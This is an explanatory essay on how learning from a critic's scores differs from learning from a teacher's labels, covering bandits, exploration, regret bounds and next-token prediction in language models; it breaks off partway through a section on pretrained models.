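# Learning from a critic and learning from a teacher: how evaluative feedback differs from supervised and unsupervised learning

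## What a teacher, a critic and unlabelled data each tell a learner

Machine learning is the study of programs that get better at a task through data or experience, without a programmer spelling out every rule. Researchers usually sort the signals these programs learn from into three kinds. In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the correct answer for each example. In reinforcement learning, a critic scores whatever the learner did. In unsupervised learning, the program gets neither answers nor scores and looks for structure in the data. A person or another program can act as the teacher or the critic, and the outcome of the learner's actions can also serve as the critic.

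### One image, three signals

A program is learning to identify handwritten digits, 0 to 9, from small images. Early in training, it is given a 7 with a short top bar and classifies it as a 1.

A teacher gives the program the correct answer, 7. The program would have received the same 7 if it had guessed 9, guessed correctly, or made no guess. This means someone can write all the labels months before training starts and supply them all at once.

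If a learner guesses that an image shows a 1 and the critic says "wrong", the learner can rule out 1, but nine digits remain. Nobody could have prepared this verdict before knowing the guess, because it judges the guess rather than the image.

Without a teacher or a critic, the program has only a large pile of images. It can still learn a good deal by grouping similar images, such as those with a closed loop or those made of a single stroke. But it cannot discover that people call the single stroke "one". It may also put sevens with a crossbar in a separate group from plain sevens, or group sloppy fours with nines, and nothing in the images shows that either choice is a mistake.

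The signal a designer can get depends on what people can do. Barto and Dietterich contrast two kinds of task in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*. People read handwriting easily but can't explain how they do it, so they can provide examples but can't write a program. Hardly anyone can provide examples of master-level chess or of running a national power grid efficiently, but people can still score an attempt.

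### The definitions

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define the two kinds of feedback by their relation to the learner's action. Purely evaluative feedback "depends entirely on the action taken". It indicates how good that action was, but not whether another would have been better or worse. Purely instructive feedback gives the correct action and "is independent of the action taken".

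An easy way to tell evaluative feedback from instructive feedback is to keep the image fixed and change the guess. If changing the guess from 1 to 7 changes the signal from "wrong" to "right", the feedback is evaluative, but if the signal is 7 for both guesses, it is instructive.

Nothing else about the feedback matters to the definition. A single number can be instructive, as when a colleague says "set the thermostat to 21" and so gives the correct action. Feedback without a number, such as "wrong", can be evaluative. Feedback also doesn't have to please or hurt the learner, a point Barto (1995) makes in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* about the psychological overtones of the word "reinforcement".

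The digit task departs from purely evaluative feedback in one respect. When the program guesses 7 and is told "right", the feedback identifies the correct answer and rules out any better guess. It does so only because the program's designer has built in the fact that every image has exactly one correct digit. If the program instead received a mark of 6 on a scale with no stated maximum, it would lose this extra information, because a 6 might be the best mark available or a poor one.

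### Policy, reward, loss and gradient

A learner's *policy*, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. The rule is usually a set of probabilities, where π(a) is the probability that the learner takes action a, written π(a|s) when the situation s needs to be specified. In the digit task, an action is naming a digit. Suppose that for the image of the 7, the program has π(1) = 0.5, π(7) = 0.3 and π(9) = 0.2, with zero for the other digits.

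The *reward* is the number that the critic assigns, here 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". Before the program has drawn its guess, its *expected reward* is the average over the guesses it might make, each weighted by its probability:

expected reward = Σ π(a) r(a), summed over all actions a,

where r(a) is the reward that action a earns, or earns on average if chance plays a part. For the 7 this comes to 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.3.

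A *loss*, by contrast, measures how far an output is from the correct answer, so it can't be computed without that answer. The learner tries to make it small. The simplest loss that Barto and Dietterich give is 0 for a correct class and 1 for any other; for numerical predictions they give the squared error. Supervised learning aims to minimise the expected loss, an average over inputs weighted by how often each occurs, so mistakes on common inputs count more than mistakes on rare ones. For a program that outputs probabilities, practitioners mostly use −ln π(correct answer). In this example that is −ln 0.3, about 1.2, and it shrinks to zero as π(7) approaches 1.

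The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each of a neural network's many adjustable numbers. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. Training moves every number a small step against its slope. To maximise expected reward, the learner instead steps along its gradient.

A label shows how the program's output should change. The target puts probability 1 on the digit 7 and 0 on everything else. Subtracting the program's actual output from the target gives an error vector of ten numbers, with +0.7 for the 7, −0.5 for the 1, −0.2 for the 9, and zeros elsewhere. The critic's verdict on a guess of 1 is the single number 0. Barto explains that a supervised error vector carries directional information about how to change the behaviour, while an evaluation carries none, even when it is the magnitude of an error vector. In this example the magnitude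 is about 0.88. A program that received only this number would have the size of its error but no indication of which digit to favour.

### Looking for a phone signal

In many of the tasks for which people need a critic, nobody knows the right answer. The digit task is misleading in this respect because somebody evidently knows that the image shows a 7, which makes the critic look like a teacher who is withholding the answer.

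Barto and Dietterich give the example of a person with a mobile phone in an unfamiliar place with poor coverage. The person walks about, watching the signal indicator or asking "Do you hear me now?". Each reading or reply rates the spot where the person is standing, but doesn't show where a good spot is or which direction to try next. So the person keeps moving until they find an adequate signal or settle for the best one they found.

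In symbols, x is a location, R(x) is the signal strength there, and x* is the location where R is highest. Barto and Dietterich identify two differences from supervised learning. First, the walker chooses each x, whereas the examples in supervised learning come from a fixed source, such as images of whatever characters people happen to write. Second, the walker only needs to find x*, not to predict R everywhere. A mental map that was badly wrong about the reception on every street would still work if its peak were in the right place.

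One can also define a loss for the walker as R(x*) − R(x), the strength missed by standing at x instead of x*. Barto and Dietterich call this the regret, but add that it is rarely useful, because measuring it requires knowing x*, and a walker who knows x* can go there directly.

This search becomes learning when the walker remembers the good corner, goes straight to it the next time a call is due in the same neighbourhood, and over the years builds up a stock of such corners. In the supervised version of the task, by contrast, somebody lists the best spot in each of several example neighbourhoods, and the learner has to work out from the list where to stand in a new one.

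### Why researchers count a third kind of learning

Sutton and Barto treat reinforcement learning as a third category, separate from supervised and unsupervised learning. The phone walker has no examples of correct behaviour, but they would not call its learning unsupervised, because the aims differ. Unsupervised learning typically looks for hidden structure in unlabelled data, while reinforcement learning tries to maximise a reward. They grant that finding structure can help, but it does not by itself solve the reward problem.

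A program that has sorted images of digits into ten perfect clusters, one per digit, still does no better than chance at naming them. But once a critic starts judging its guesses, the clusters help a lot, because a single "right" identifies the digit for the whole cluster.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a handbook article, Barto reports that some researchers consider reinforcement learning supervised because a reward is a kind of supervision, while others consider it unsupervised because a reward is not like a label. He sees some truth in both views but accepts neither. In *reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, the writer reports having used "supervised" for any learning from concrete feedback, including both prediction accuracy and game scores, but having come to think this was probably a mistake.

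Barto distinguishes learning from a critic by the conflict between exploiting what already works and exploring, or trying actions of uncertain value to learn about them. He notes that this conflict also arises in supervised and unsupervised learning if the learner influences which examples it sees. For example, a program that chooses which images to send to a human labeller must choose what to explore, but the feedback it gets is still instructive. Exploration is therefore a less reliable marker of learning from a critic than feedback that depends on the action taken.

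Bista (2026) still sets out the three-way division in the first chapter of *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook that covers work up to current reasoning models.

### Evaluative, sampled and sequential feedback

Littman's (2015) *Nature* review, *Reinforcement learning improves behaviour from evaluative feedback*, describes the field as using experience of the world and evaluative feedback to make better decisions. The field's best-known successes, such as programs that learn board games by playing them, combine three features of feedback, and it is easy to credit one with the effects of another. Feedback is *evaluative* if it rates the action taken, *sampled* if the learner meets only some of the possible situations and has to generalise to the rest, and *sequential* if actions change what happens later, so that feedback on an action may arrive long after it.

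| Task | Evaluative | Sampled | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming digits, with the correct digit supplied | no | yes | no |
| Naming digits, with "right" or "wrong" after each guess | yes | yes | no |
| Choosing again and again among the same few slot machines | yes | no (there is one situation) | no |
| Planning a route through a maze with a full map and known payoffs | yes | no | yes |
| Learning chess from wins and losses alone | yes | yes | yes |

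Ordinary supervised learning also uses sampled feedback, so sampling doesn't distinguish a critic from a teacher. The difference is clearest in the rows where feedback is evaluative and immediate. The slot machines stand for a k-armed bandit, a problem with k options, each with its own unknown average payoff, and an immediate reward after every choice. Sutton and Barto give a more serious example, a doctor choosing among experimental treatments for a series of seriously ill patients. They open their technical chapters with the bandit problem because it isolates evaluative feedback.

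If the situation varies from one choice to the next, the problem is a contextual bandit. MIT's *Reinforcement learning* (2019), a chapter of course notes, defines this as a set of possible states with a separate bandit problem for each. The digit task with verdicts is an example, since every image is a state and every state has ten arms. The chapter also lists two ways in which even a plain bandit differs from supervised learning. The learner influences what data it gets, and the mistakes it makes while learning count against it if the aim is to collect as much reward as possible along the way.

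Both of those hold even when rewards are immediate. The slot-machine player hears the result at once and still has to search. Late rewards, which people tend to blame for the difficulty of reinforcement learning, add the separate problem of working out which step earned them.

### Where the words come from

The idea of learning from consequences is older than computers. In 1911 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the "law of effect". According to this law, the bond between a situation and an animal's response grows stronger if satisfaction closely follows the response, and weaker if discomfort does. Nobody shows the animal the correct response, so the feedback is purely evaluative. Sutton and Barto trace the word "reinforcement", in the context of animal learning, to the 1927 English translation of Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes. The word's technical sense has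 since changed, and Kaelbling, Littman and Moore warn in their survey for computer scientists that the field's resemblance to psychology is limited.

In 1961 Marvin Minsky named the basic credit-assignment problem, which is working out how much credit each decision deserves when a long series of decisions ends in success. The problem doesn't arise when a teacher corrects every decision.

By then, people had already begun to confuse the two kinds of learning. According to Sutton and Barto, early builders of neural networks, among them Frank Rosenblatt, and Bernard Widrow with Ted Hoff, wrote of rewards and punishments while building systems that learned from correct answers. The confusion is understandable, because a network that learns from labels also makes an attempt, finds an error and adjusts, which looks a lot like trial and error. But it lacks the element Thorndike described, the selection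 of actions by their results with no knowledge of the correct one. To avoid this confusion, Barto prefers the phrase "generate-and-test" for learning from scores.

In *Punish/Reward*, Widrow, Gupta and Maitra (1973) described a system that learned blackjack from wins and losses alone. They called this "learning with a critic" and distinguished it from both "learning with a teacher" and "unsupervised learning". Sutton and Barto say they took the word "critic" from this paper.

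### Three things called a critic

The word "critic" has since gained two more meanings. Here it means only the source of the scores, as it did for Widrow and his colleagues.

In much of the technical literature, however, the critic is part of the learner. In an *actor-critic* system, the actor holds the policy, and the critic learns to predict how much reward is still to come, a prediction called a value function. After each action, the system checks whether the predicted future has improved, and the actor treats an improvement as positive feedback. Barto calls this learned critic the "adaptive critic" and distinguishes it from the "fixed critic", which assigns the primary reward and which evolution has wired into animals. Further experience of the rewards can correct an adaptive critic's mistaken predictions, but it won't repair a fixed critic that scores the wrong thing.

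The remaining meaning of "critic" is the closest to ordinary English. Engineers now also use the word for a language model that reads another model's work and writes comments on it. This use has a forerunner in the 1970s. *Models of Learning Systems* (Buchanan, Mitchell and colleagues, 1979) surveyed programs that learn, and Sutton and Barto note that this group used "critic" for an expert system that could do more than evaluate performance. A written comment often does more too. The comment "Wrong, the top bar makes it a 7" gives the correct answer as well as the score "wrong", so a learner that can read gets everything from it that a teacher's label would have supplied.

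## Borderline cases that test the distinction

One objection to the distinction is that a supervised loss is also an evaluation. When the program from the digit example gives the correct 7 a probability of 0.3, its loss of about 1.2 measures how wrong it was, and a different output would have produced a different loss. A critic's feedback also measures the output and changes with it. If the objection holds, a teacher is a kind of critic that knows the correct answer.

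Rothschild (2026) comes close to this view in *The New Associationism*, a philosophical paper on what modern AI suggests about human learning. He argues that labels matter because they let us evaluate the system's current performance and so guide its improvement, and that it makes little difference whether a person wrote them. His abstract describes supervised learning as "learning driven by evaluative feedback", which in Sutton and Barto's terms is the opposite of supervised learning.

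### What the learner can infer about actions it did not take

The feedback is the label, though, and the learner computes the loss from it. The learner can also compute the loss of any other output without another attempt, which it couldn't do from a score alone. For example, if it had given the 7 a probability of 0.9, its loss would have been about 0.1, and at 0.01 it would have been about 4.6.

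One way to classify a hard case is to ask what the feedback lets the learner infer about the actions it did not take. A correct answer identifies the best action even if the learner did not take it, whereas a pure score gives no information about the untaken actions. Barto and Dietterich describe the same asymmetry in terms of gradients. A supervised learner can compute a gradient from each example separately, while in reinforcement learning the gradient depends on the relative rewards of two or more actions.

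What the learner can infer also depends on what it already knows about the task. Suppose the program received the loss of 1.2 but not the label. If it knew the formula for the loss, it could work out that the label was 7, because e^−1.2 is about 0.3 and 7 was the only digit to which it had given that probability.

A label is also limited, because it identifies the best action but doesn't rank the others. The label "set the thermostat to 21" doesn't show whether 20 would be nearly as good or would kill the orchids. The designer fills this gap by choosing a loss function. Squared error, for instance, gives 20 a loss of 1 and 18 a loss of 9, regardless of how those temperatures affect the orchids.

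### Two possible answers, or a hint of direction

A learner has to decide whether a number is prime. If it answers yes and the feedback is "wrong", the correct answer must be no. This feedback is evaluative by Sutton and Barto's definition because it depends on the learner's guess, yet it gives the learner the same information as a label.

This works only if exactly one answer is right and the verdict is reliable. Suppose a doctor has two treatments, which cure 10% and 20% of patients. If one fails, the doctor can't conclude that the other would have worked. Sutton and Barto simulated a learner that always draws this conclusion. It kept switching between the two options, because both fail at least 80% of the time. With success rates of 80% and 90%, the same learner took each success as proof that it had chosen correctly, and could easily get stuck on the worse option. In both tasks it learned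 to pick the better option only slightly more than half the time.

More possible answers also weaken the inference, as with the nine digits that remain after a wrong guess.

When the possible actions have an order, "too high" gives more information than "wrong". Someone guessing a number from 1 to 100 who tries 50 and hears "too high" can rule out 51 numbers at once. By always guessing the middle of the remaining numbers, the guesser will find the right one in at most seven attempts, while a guesser who hears only "right" or "wrong" might need 99 to be sure of finding it. The reply "too high" still depends on the guess, but it includes a direction, which Barto and Dietterich's phone walker lacks.

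A distance can be more informative than a direction when the learner has only one number to set. After a guess of 50, "you are off by 12" leaves only 38 and 62 as candidates. But when there are many numbers to set, as in a neural network, a single overall distance leaves infinitely many candidates, while "too high" or "too low" for each number still shows which way to move it.

### A score for every action

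An investor who buys one share can look up afterwards what every other share returned that day. These returns are scores, and nobody has told her which share to buy. But the feedback is still instructive, because it covers all the actions she didn't take and is the same whichever share she bought (as long as her purchase is too small to move the price). It also gives more information than a label, which wouldn't show which share came second. One day's returns are noisy, so she'll need many days of them, but she can learn that a share is bad without buying it.

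In the digit task, a list like this would have a 1 next to the 7 and a 0 next to each of the other nine digits, which is the same target a label supplies. So when a question has one right answer, a label gives the same information as a complete list of scores.

### A preference between two attempts

People who train language models often show an annotator two answers from the model and ask which is better. The choice depends on what the model wrote. It gives no information about a third answer, and both answers could be terrible. A preference between the learner's own attempts is therefore evaluative by the test of untaken actions.

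Barto and Dietterich explain why evaluative feedback forces the learner to search. Being the better of two alternatives is a relative property, so the learner has to examine the worse one as well. By contrast, a person looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory will recognise the name on sight and can stop there. A preference has the advantage of including a comparison, which a single mark on an unknown scale lacks, but it doesn't show how much better the preferred alternative is.

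Small changes to the set-up can change whether feedback counts as evaluative or instructive. If a person wrote the preferred answer, the feedback is partly instructive, because it shows the learner an action it did not take and gives it something better to copy, though not necessarily the best possible answer. If a second program has to predict which answer the annotator will choose, the annotator's choice is the correct output for that program, whatever it predicted. The same choice is evaluative for the program that writes the answers and instructive for the program that predicts the choice, so a designer can't classify the feedback without specifying which program is learning from it.

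### One acceptable answer among many

A sentence may have dozens of good translations, but a teacher usually supplies only one. The learner finds out that this translation is good and learns nothing about the others, yet standard training treats them all as wrong. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Diversity or Precision?* that the usual loss for these models amounts to a positive reward for the recorded token and zero reward for every other token, whether it is a synonym or nonsense.

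They also tried to soften this in one version of training by giving a small reward of 0.1 to non-matching tokens among the model's 100 most likely, to protect plausible alternatives. This brought no clear gain over the usual loss, and a version that concentrated probability more heavily on the recorded token did best. However, their benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, where most questions have a definite right answer, so the results are weak evidence about translations or essays.

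Many labels together can also show that more than one answer is acceptable, even though each label gives only one. Suppose that in a large collection of text, "She caught the" continues with "bus" 60% of the time and "train" 40% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts those proportions, so a model that sees enough examples will learn that both are acceptable.

### Predicting the next token

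Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token of existing text. The model receives "She caught the" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up the actual next token, here "bus", and adjusts the model to make that token more likely.

Learning to predict the next word of a text is supervised learning in form, since every position in the text provides an input and a target. Rothschild calls it supervised learning "in the straightforward sense", with automatically generated labels. It can look unsupervised because nobody has labelled the text, but "self-supervised", the term used in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), is more exact. In content it is imitation, because people wrote the text. Each example records a situation (the words so far) and what a person did in it (the next word), as a demonstration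 does.

These descriptions are compatible because they concern different aspects of the target, namely where it came from, how training uses it, and what it records. The feedback is clearly instructive by the test of untaken actions, because "bus" remains the target whatever the model predicted, and the training program can compute the loss of any other prediction. But the target is "correct" only in the sense that the writer wrote it, and the writer may have been mistaken or lying.

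### Next-token prediction as a guessing game

It is also possible to describe the same training as learning from a critic. Each token becomes a complete episode: the model draws a token a with probability π(a), and the critic compares it with the real next token x. The gradient of the expected reward is then

∇ Σ π(a) r(a) = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ln π(a),

because ∇ln π(a) equals ∇π(a)/π(a). Supervised training increases ln π(x), and the gradient of that is ∇π(x)/π(x). Wu and colleagues show that the two gradients are identical if the reward is

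r(a) = 1/π(a) when a = x, and 0 otherwise,

provided that the reward counts as a fixed number when one takes the gradient.

This reward is unusual because it is larger for less probable tokens. Matching a token that had a probability of 0.3 gives a reward of about 3.3, and matching one that had a probability of 0.001 gives 1,000. The model draws the rarer token only once in a thousand attempts on average, and the larger reward exactly offsets this.

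With a plain reward of 1 for a match, the average push towards the right token shrinks in proportion to π(x), the probability the model gives that token, so the model learns least when that probability is low. The plain reward also changes the goal, because it favours always guessing the most likely token over guessing in the true proportions. In the example of the bus and the train, a model that guesses in the true proportions will match the text 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a model that always guesses "bus" will match it 60% of the time.

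Even with the odd reward, a critic in this equation is still less informative than a teacher. Computing the sum over the whole vocabulary exactly requires knowing which token is x, and that means having the label. A learner with only a critic has to sample tokens and wait for one to match x. Its updates would be correct on average, but if x was unlikely, nearly all of them would be zero and a few would be very large.

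*One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns the guessing game into a working method. At each position in an example solution, the program draws 256 tokens from a slightly flattened version of the model's own probabilities. It gives a reward of 1 to each draw that matches the text and −0.1 to each that doesn't. If the true token is never drawn, it contributes nothing to the loss, even though the program has access to it. This will happen about 77% of the time for a token with a one-in-a-thousand chance per draw.

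Discarding this information still seemed to help. Ming and colleagues trained five models on 5,000 mathematics problems, and all five averaged higher on mathematics tests than after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, by about 1 to almost 9 points. They attribute the gains to training on the model's own guesses. But the guesses that match the true token contribute, on average, the ordinary loss multiplied by the chance of drawing that token, so the method also gives less weight to tokens the model finds unlikely. This weighting, rather than the guessing itself, could explain some of the gain.

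A critic has a clearer use where the text contains no label for what the model should do. Dong and colleagues had a model write out a chain of reasoning before each prediction, and gave it a reward of 1 if the prediction matched the text and 0 if it didn't. The text contains the next token but not the reasoning that leads to it, so the model has to produce the reasoning itself, and a failed attempt doesn't show how other reasoning would have done. On the hardest tokens in a set of competition mathematics, the trained model predicted correctly 23.75% of the time, while the original model scored 20.43% when predicting directly and only 1.41% when it reasoned first. The comparison slightly favors the trained model, which had extra training on competition mathematics that the original lacked.

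*RLP* (2025) describes a graded version, in which the reward is how much a thought improves the model's prediction of the real next token. The objection about the loss is right in this case, because the improvement in loss serves as a score, but the score is for the thought, which has no label.

### One category under two names

In an Alignment Forum post, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano stopped using "supervised" as a name for all training on concrete feedback and instead used "reinforcement" for any training in which the algorithm receives its objective as numbers. He argued that Sutton and Barto's informal definition of reinforcement learning covers everything he had in mind if "actions" include cognitive ones, such as updating a representation. He conceded that his category was much broader than what people normally mean by the term.

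Christiano treats learning from labels as a kind of reinforcement learning, and Rothschild classifies much of reinforcement learning as supervised, but both still need the distinction. For Christiano, supervised learning is the special case in which the information the algorithm receives doesn't depend on its behaviour, so the algorithm needs no explicit exploration and can reuse its data. Rothschild calls a win or a loss at chess a "non-directional" signal, and credits researchers with ingenuity for turning it into targets that a network can learn from. He also warns that almost any learning problem can be trivially framed as supervised, and he cares about whether the signal is precise and tractable enough to drive learning.

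### What is sharp and what is a matter of degree

| Feedback | Depends on the learner's action? | What the learner can infer about untaken actions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct digit | no | which one is best | instructive |
| "Wrong", with ten possible digits | yes | one of the other nine is right | mostly evaluative |
| "Wrong", with two possible answers | yes | the other one is right | evaluative in form, instructive in content |
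| "Too high" | yes | the right one is lower | in between |
| A score for every action | no | how good each one is | instructive, and richer than a label |
| A preference between the learner's own two attempts | yes | nothing about a third | evaluative |
| One of many acceptable answers | no | this one is good, the others may be too | instructive but incomplete |
| The next token of a text | no | which one the writer chose | instructive |
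| "Match" or "no match" after a chain of reasoning | yes | nothing about other reasoning | evaluative |

The distinction is clearest in the third column. Once a designer has specified the task, the learner's action and what the learner already knows, what it can infer about the actions it didn't take is definite. A correct answer identifies the best action however badly the learner did, while a score alone doesn't rule out any of the others. Feedback between these two extremes varies in how many actions it rules out and how reliably.

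Barto and Dietterich concede that modern methods blur some of these distinctions, and they doubt that definitive definitions serve a useful purpose. They seem right about what to call the methods. But if the feedback doesn't indicate how good the other actions are, and the learner has no other source of information about them, it can find out only by trying them.

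## Why learning from scores requires trying things out

Someone who looks for a phone signal and finds three bars doesn't know whether to stay put. Three bars could be the best reading in the neighbourhood or the worst. Barto and Dietterich trace this difficulty to the logic of the task, so a cleverer learner wouldn't escape it. Their argument goes like this:

1. The learner's goal is to find the action with the highest reward.
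2. Having the highest reward is a relative property, so nobody can recognise the best action by examining it alone.
3. A score gives information only about the action the learner took.
4. Therefore the learner can't find out which action is best without also taking worse ones.

A learner can use a great deal of knowledge to choose what to try. Barto and Dietterich note that many people take "trial and error" to mean acting at random, but an action counts as a trial as long as the learner can't accurately deduce its result beforehand.

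### When the learner knows the top score

Suppose the phone's indicator has five bars and the walker reaches a spot that shows all five. The search is over because no other spot can show more. The search in the digit task likewise ends when the critic says "right".

A learner that knows the top score can tell when to stop searching, but it still has to find the action that earns that score. A program that knows nothing about an image and guesses the ten digits in random order will need 5.5 guesses on average to find the correct one. With 1,000 possible labels, it will need about 500. It avoids trying worse actions only if its first guess happens to be correct.

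If chance affects the scores, even a top score isn't enough reason for the learner to stop trying alternatives, because a single score may be luck. For example, one patient's recovery doesn't establish a treatment's recovery rate.

The assumption that a score gives information only about the action taken can also be wrong. The walker knows that reception rarely changes much within a metre, so each reading also applies to the area just around it. In general, a learner can skip some trials if it knows how the rewards of different actions are related.

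### How a greedy learner gets stuck

A player at a row of slot machines doesn't know which one pays best, and the payouts vary by chance. On each play, the player must choose between exploiting the machine with the best average so far and exploring another. The right balance depends partly on how many plays are left. Exploring on the last play is pointless. With a thousand plays left, a few trials of a machine that may be slightly better than the current favourite could eventually win many times more than they lose.

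Sutton and Barto measured how much reward a learner loses by never exploring. They generated 2,000 problems with ten actions each. They drew each action's true average reward from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each reward was that average plus noise with the same standard deviation. The learner had 1,000 steps per problem and estimated each action's value as the average of the rewards it had received from that action, starting at 0. A *greedy* learner, which always took the action with the highest estimate, levelled off at a reward of about 1 per step, while the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems.

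In most of the other two-thirds of the problems, the learner probably never tried the best action. If its first choice gives a reward of 0.8, the other nine estimates are still 0, so it chooses the same action again and switches only if that action's average falls below 0. Sutton and Barto say instead that the best action's first rewards were disappointing and the learner never returned to it. That can happen, but an action worth 1.55 on average gives a first reward below 0 only about 6% of the time.

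A simple remedy is to choose at random on a small fraction of steps. A learner that did this on 10% of steps usually found the best action early, but its random choices kept it from taking that action more than 91% of the time. With 1%, it improved more slowly but would do better in the end. Another remedy, which uses no deliberate randomness, is to start with high estimates. Sutton and Barto set every starting estimate to +5, far above the reward any action was likely to give. Each action the learner tried then gave less reward than estimated, so even a greedy learner tried every action several times before it settled.

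Without noise, a single try would show an action's true value, and Sutton and Barto suggest that a greedy learner might then do best. It would still need something, such as high starting estimates, to make it try each action once. If the values change over time, it also has to keep retrying the actions it has rejected.

### How much the search costs

*Regret* is the total reward that the single best action would have earned over many rounds minus the total the learner earned. A learner still searching for the best action can't measure its regret, but mathematicians can prove how large it will be.

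A learner chooses one of K actions in each of T rounds and earns a reward between 0 and 1. If it sees after each round what every action would have earned, like the investor who looks up all the share prices, it can keep its regret to the order of √(T ln K). If it sees only the reward of its own action, it can keep its regret to the order of √(KT). For 10,000 rounds and 100 actions, these are about 215 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

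In the first case, the learner can keep a running total for all 100 actions and favour those with the best totals. It goes wrong only when luck puts a worse action ahead. Over T rounds, luck shifts a total by about √T, and it shifts the luckiest of K totals by only about √(ln K) times as much. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) credits the resulting √(T ln K) bound to Littlestone and Warmuth, who proved it for a set of prediction rules, the simplest being a fixed list of K actions.

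In the second case, the learner splits its 10,000 rounds among 100 actions, so each gets about 100 tries. An average of 100 noisy rewards can easily be off by about 0.1, which makes it hard to identify an action that is better by 0.1. Losing 0.1 per round for 10,000 rounds adds up to 1,000. More generally, with T rounds and K actions, T/K tries per action leave an uncertainty of about √(K/T), so the loss over T rounds is about T × √(K/T) = √(KT).

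The proofs are in Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. They show that for any learner and any T, there is a set of K slot machines on which the learner's regret is at least of order √(KT). They also give an algorithm, Exp3, that comes close to this limit. It works as follows:

- Exp3 keeps a weight for each action. It usually picks actions in proportion to their weights, but with probability γ it picks one completely at random.
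- It divides the reward it receives by the probability it had of picking that action, and records 0 for every other action.
- It raises the weight of the chosen action exponentially with this adjusted reward.

Dividing each reward by the probability of picking its action makes up for the rewards that the learner didn't see. If an action has a reward of 0.6 and a 5% chance of being picked, its estimated reward is 0.6/0.05 = 12 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. The reward of 1/π(a) in the next-token guessing game uses the same method. In both cases the estimates vary wildly, and the problem gets worse with more actions.

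Auer and colleagues prove that the expected regret of Exp3 is at most

(e − 1)γT + (K ln K)/γ.

Choosing at random more often increases the first term and reduces the second. In the example, the best γ is about 0.16, which gives a bound of about 5,600. That is a weak guarantee when the largest possible regret is 10,000, but it holds however the payouts arise, even if an opponent fixed them all in advance.

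Lai and Robbins had shown earlier that for one fixed set of slot machines, regret needs to grow only like ln T in the long run. Auer and colleagues explain that this doesn't conflict with their own result, which allows the machines to depend on T. For a longer game, one can choose machines whose averages are closer together and so harder to tell apart.

### Classification from "right" or "wrong"

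A payout from one slot machine gives no information about the next machine, but a rule that correctly labels one image of a 7 will often work for another. Learning from evaluative feedback could therefore take fewer guesses, since the learner wouldn't have to search through all the labels for every image.

*Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) builds on the Perceptron, a simple classifier that computes a number for each label and picks the label with the highest number. After a mistake, the Perceptron adds the input to the weights of the correct label and subtracts it from the weights of the label it picked. A learner that is told only that its label was wrong knows which label to lower but not which to raise. The paper's algorithm, the Banditron, therefore guesses a random label in a small fraction of rounds. When a random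 guess is right, the Banditron can add the input to that label's weights. It scales up this addition to make up for how rarely it happens, so that on average its update is exactly the Perceptron's.

Of 673,768 Reuters news stories with four possible topics, the Perceptron, which saw the labels, misclassified 5.3%, and the Banditron misclassified 16.3%. The Banditron guessed at random 5% of the time, and three in four such guesses would be wrong, so random guesses explain at most about 4 percentage points of the gap. The rest comes from the Banditron learning more slowly. Its error rate was still falling at the end, at a rate comparable to the Perceptron's.

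Some of these extra mistakes are due to the Banditron itself. If no linear rule fits the data well, its proven bound on extra mistakes grows like T^(2/3), whereas a later algorithm, *Newtron*, has a bound of order √T under one particular measure of loss. But no algorithm can avoid all of the extra mistakes.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules for naming digits, one of which is perfect, and the learner always gives the most common answer among the remaining rules. If it sees the correct label after each mistake, it can discard every rule that gave a different answer. That is at least half of them, so it will make at most about ten mistakes. If it is told only that its answer was wrong, it can discard only the rules that gave that answer, which may be barely a tenth. Kakade and colleagues show that the number of mistakes is then at most K ln|H|, where K is the number of possible answers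 and |H| is the number of rules, or about 69 in this example.

Daniely and Halbertal proved that this pattern is general. Hearing only "right" or "wrong" multiplies the number of extra mistakes by at most about K if some rule is perfect, and by at most about √K if none is, ignoring logarithmic factors. The increase reaches the full factor when the candidate rules include every possible assignment of labels to images. Naming one image correctly then doesn't help with the next, so the learner has to search through the labels again for each image.

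It remained unclear whether the √K was really unavoidable when each image has only one correct label. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, noticed that earlier proofs relied on examples with many correct labels. For a single correct label they found that the regret of the best possible learner is, up to logarithmic factors,

the smaller of |H| + √T and √(KT).

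The first expression doesn't include K, the number of labels. So the extra regret from having more labels disappears when the learner has fewer than about √(KT) candidate rules, which is 1,000 in the running example. Testing the rules adds a one-off amount to such a learner's regret, and after that its regret grows as slowly as if it saw the labels.

To show that the cost returns with more rules, Erez and colleagues hide one useful fact among many useless ones. With the same numbers, imagine ten images that appear equally often. A default label is right a third of the time on each of them. For one image, though, one of 100 other labels is right two-thirds of the time. A learner that always gives the default answer misses out on a third of a point each time that image appears, or about 333 points over 10,000 rounds. A learner that looks for the hidden pair may have to test all 1,000 combinations,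 and each failed test costs the third of a point that the default would have earned, again about 333. (The full proof adds small probabilities for the other labels, so that every image always has a correct one.)

These figures count the mistakes made during learning. If only the final rule matters, the number of labels still affects how many examples a learner needs. Erez and colleagues show that a learner may need a number of examples proportional to K/ε to get within ε of the best rule's error rate, but they leave open whether any algorithm can succeed with close to that many.

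### Starting from a pretrained model

If each possible answer counts as an action, a language model has far too many actions for any of these bounds to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible answers of 20 tokens. A learner that started from random output would in practice never produce a particular one.

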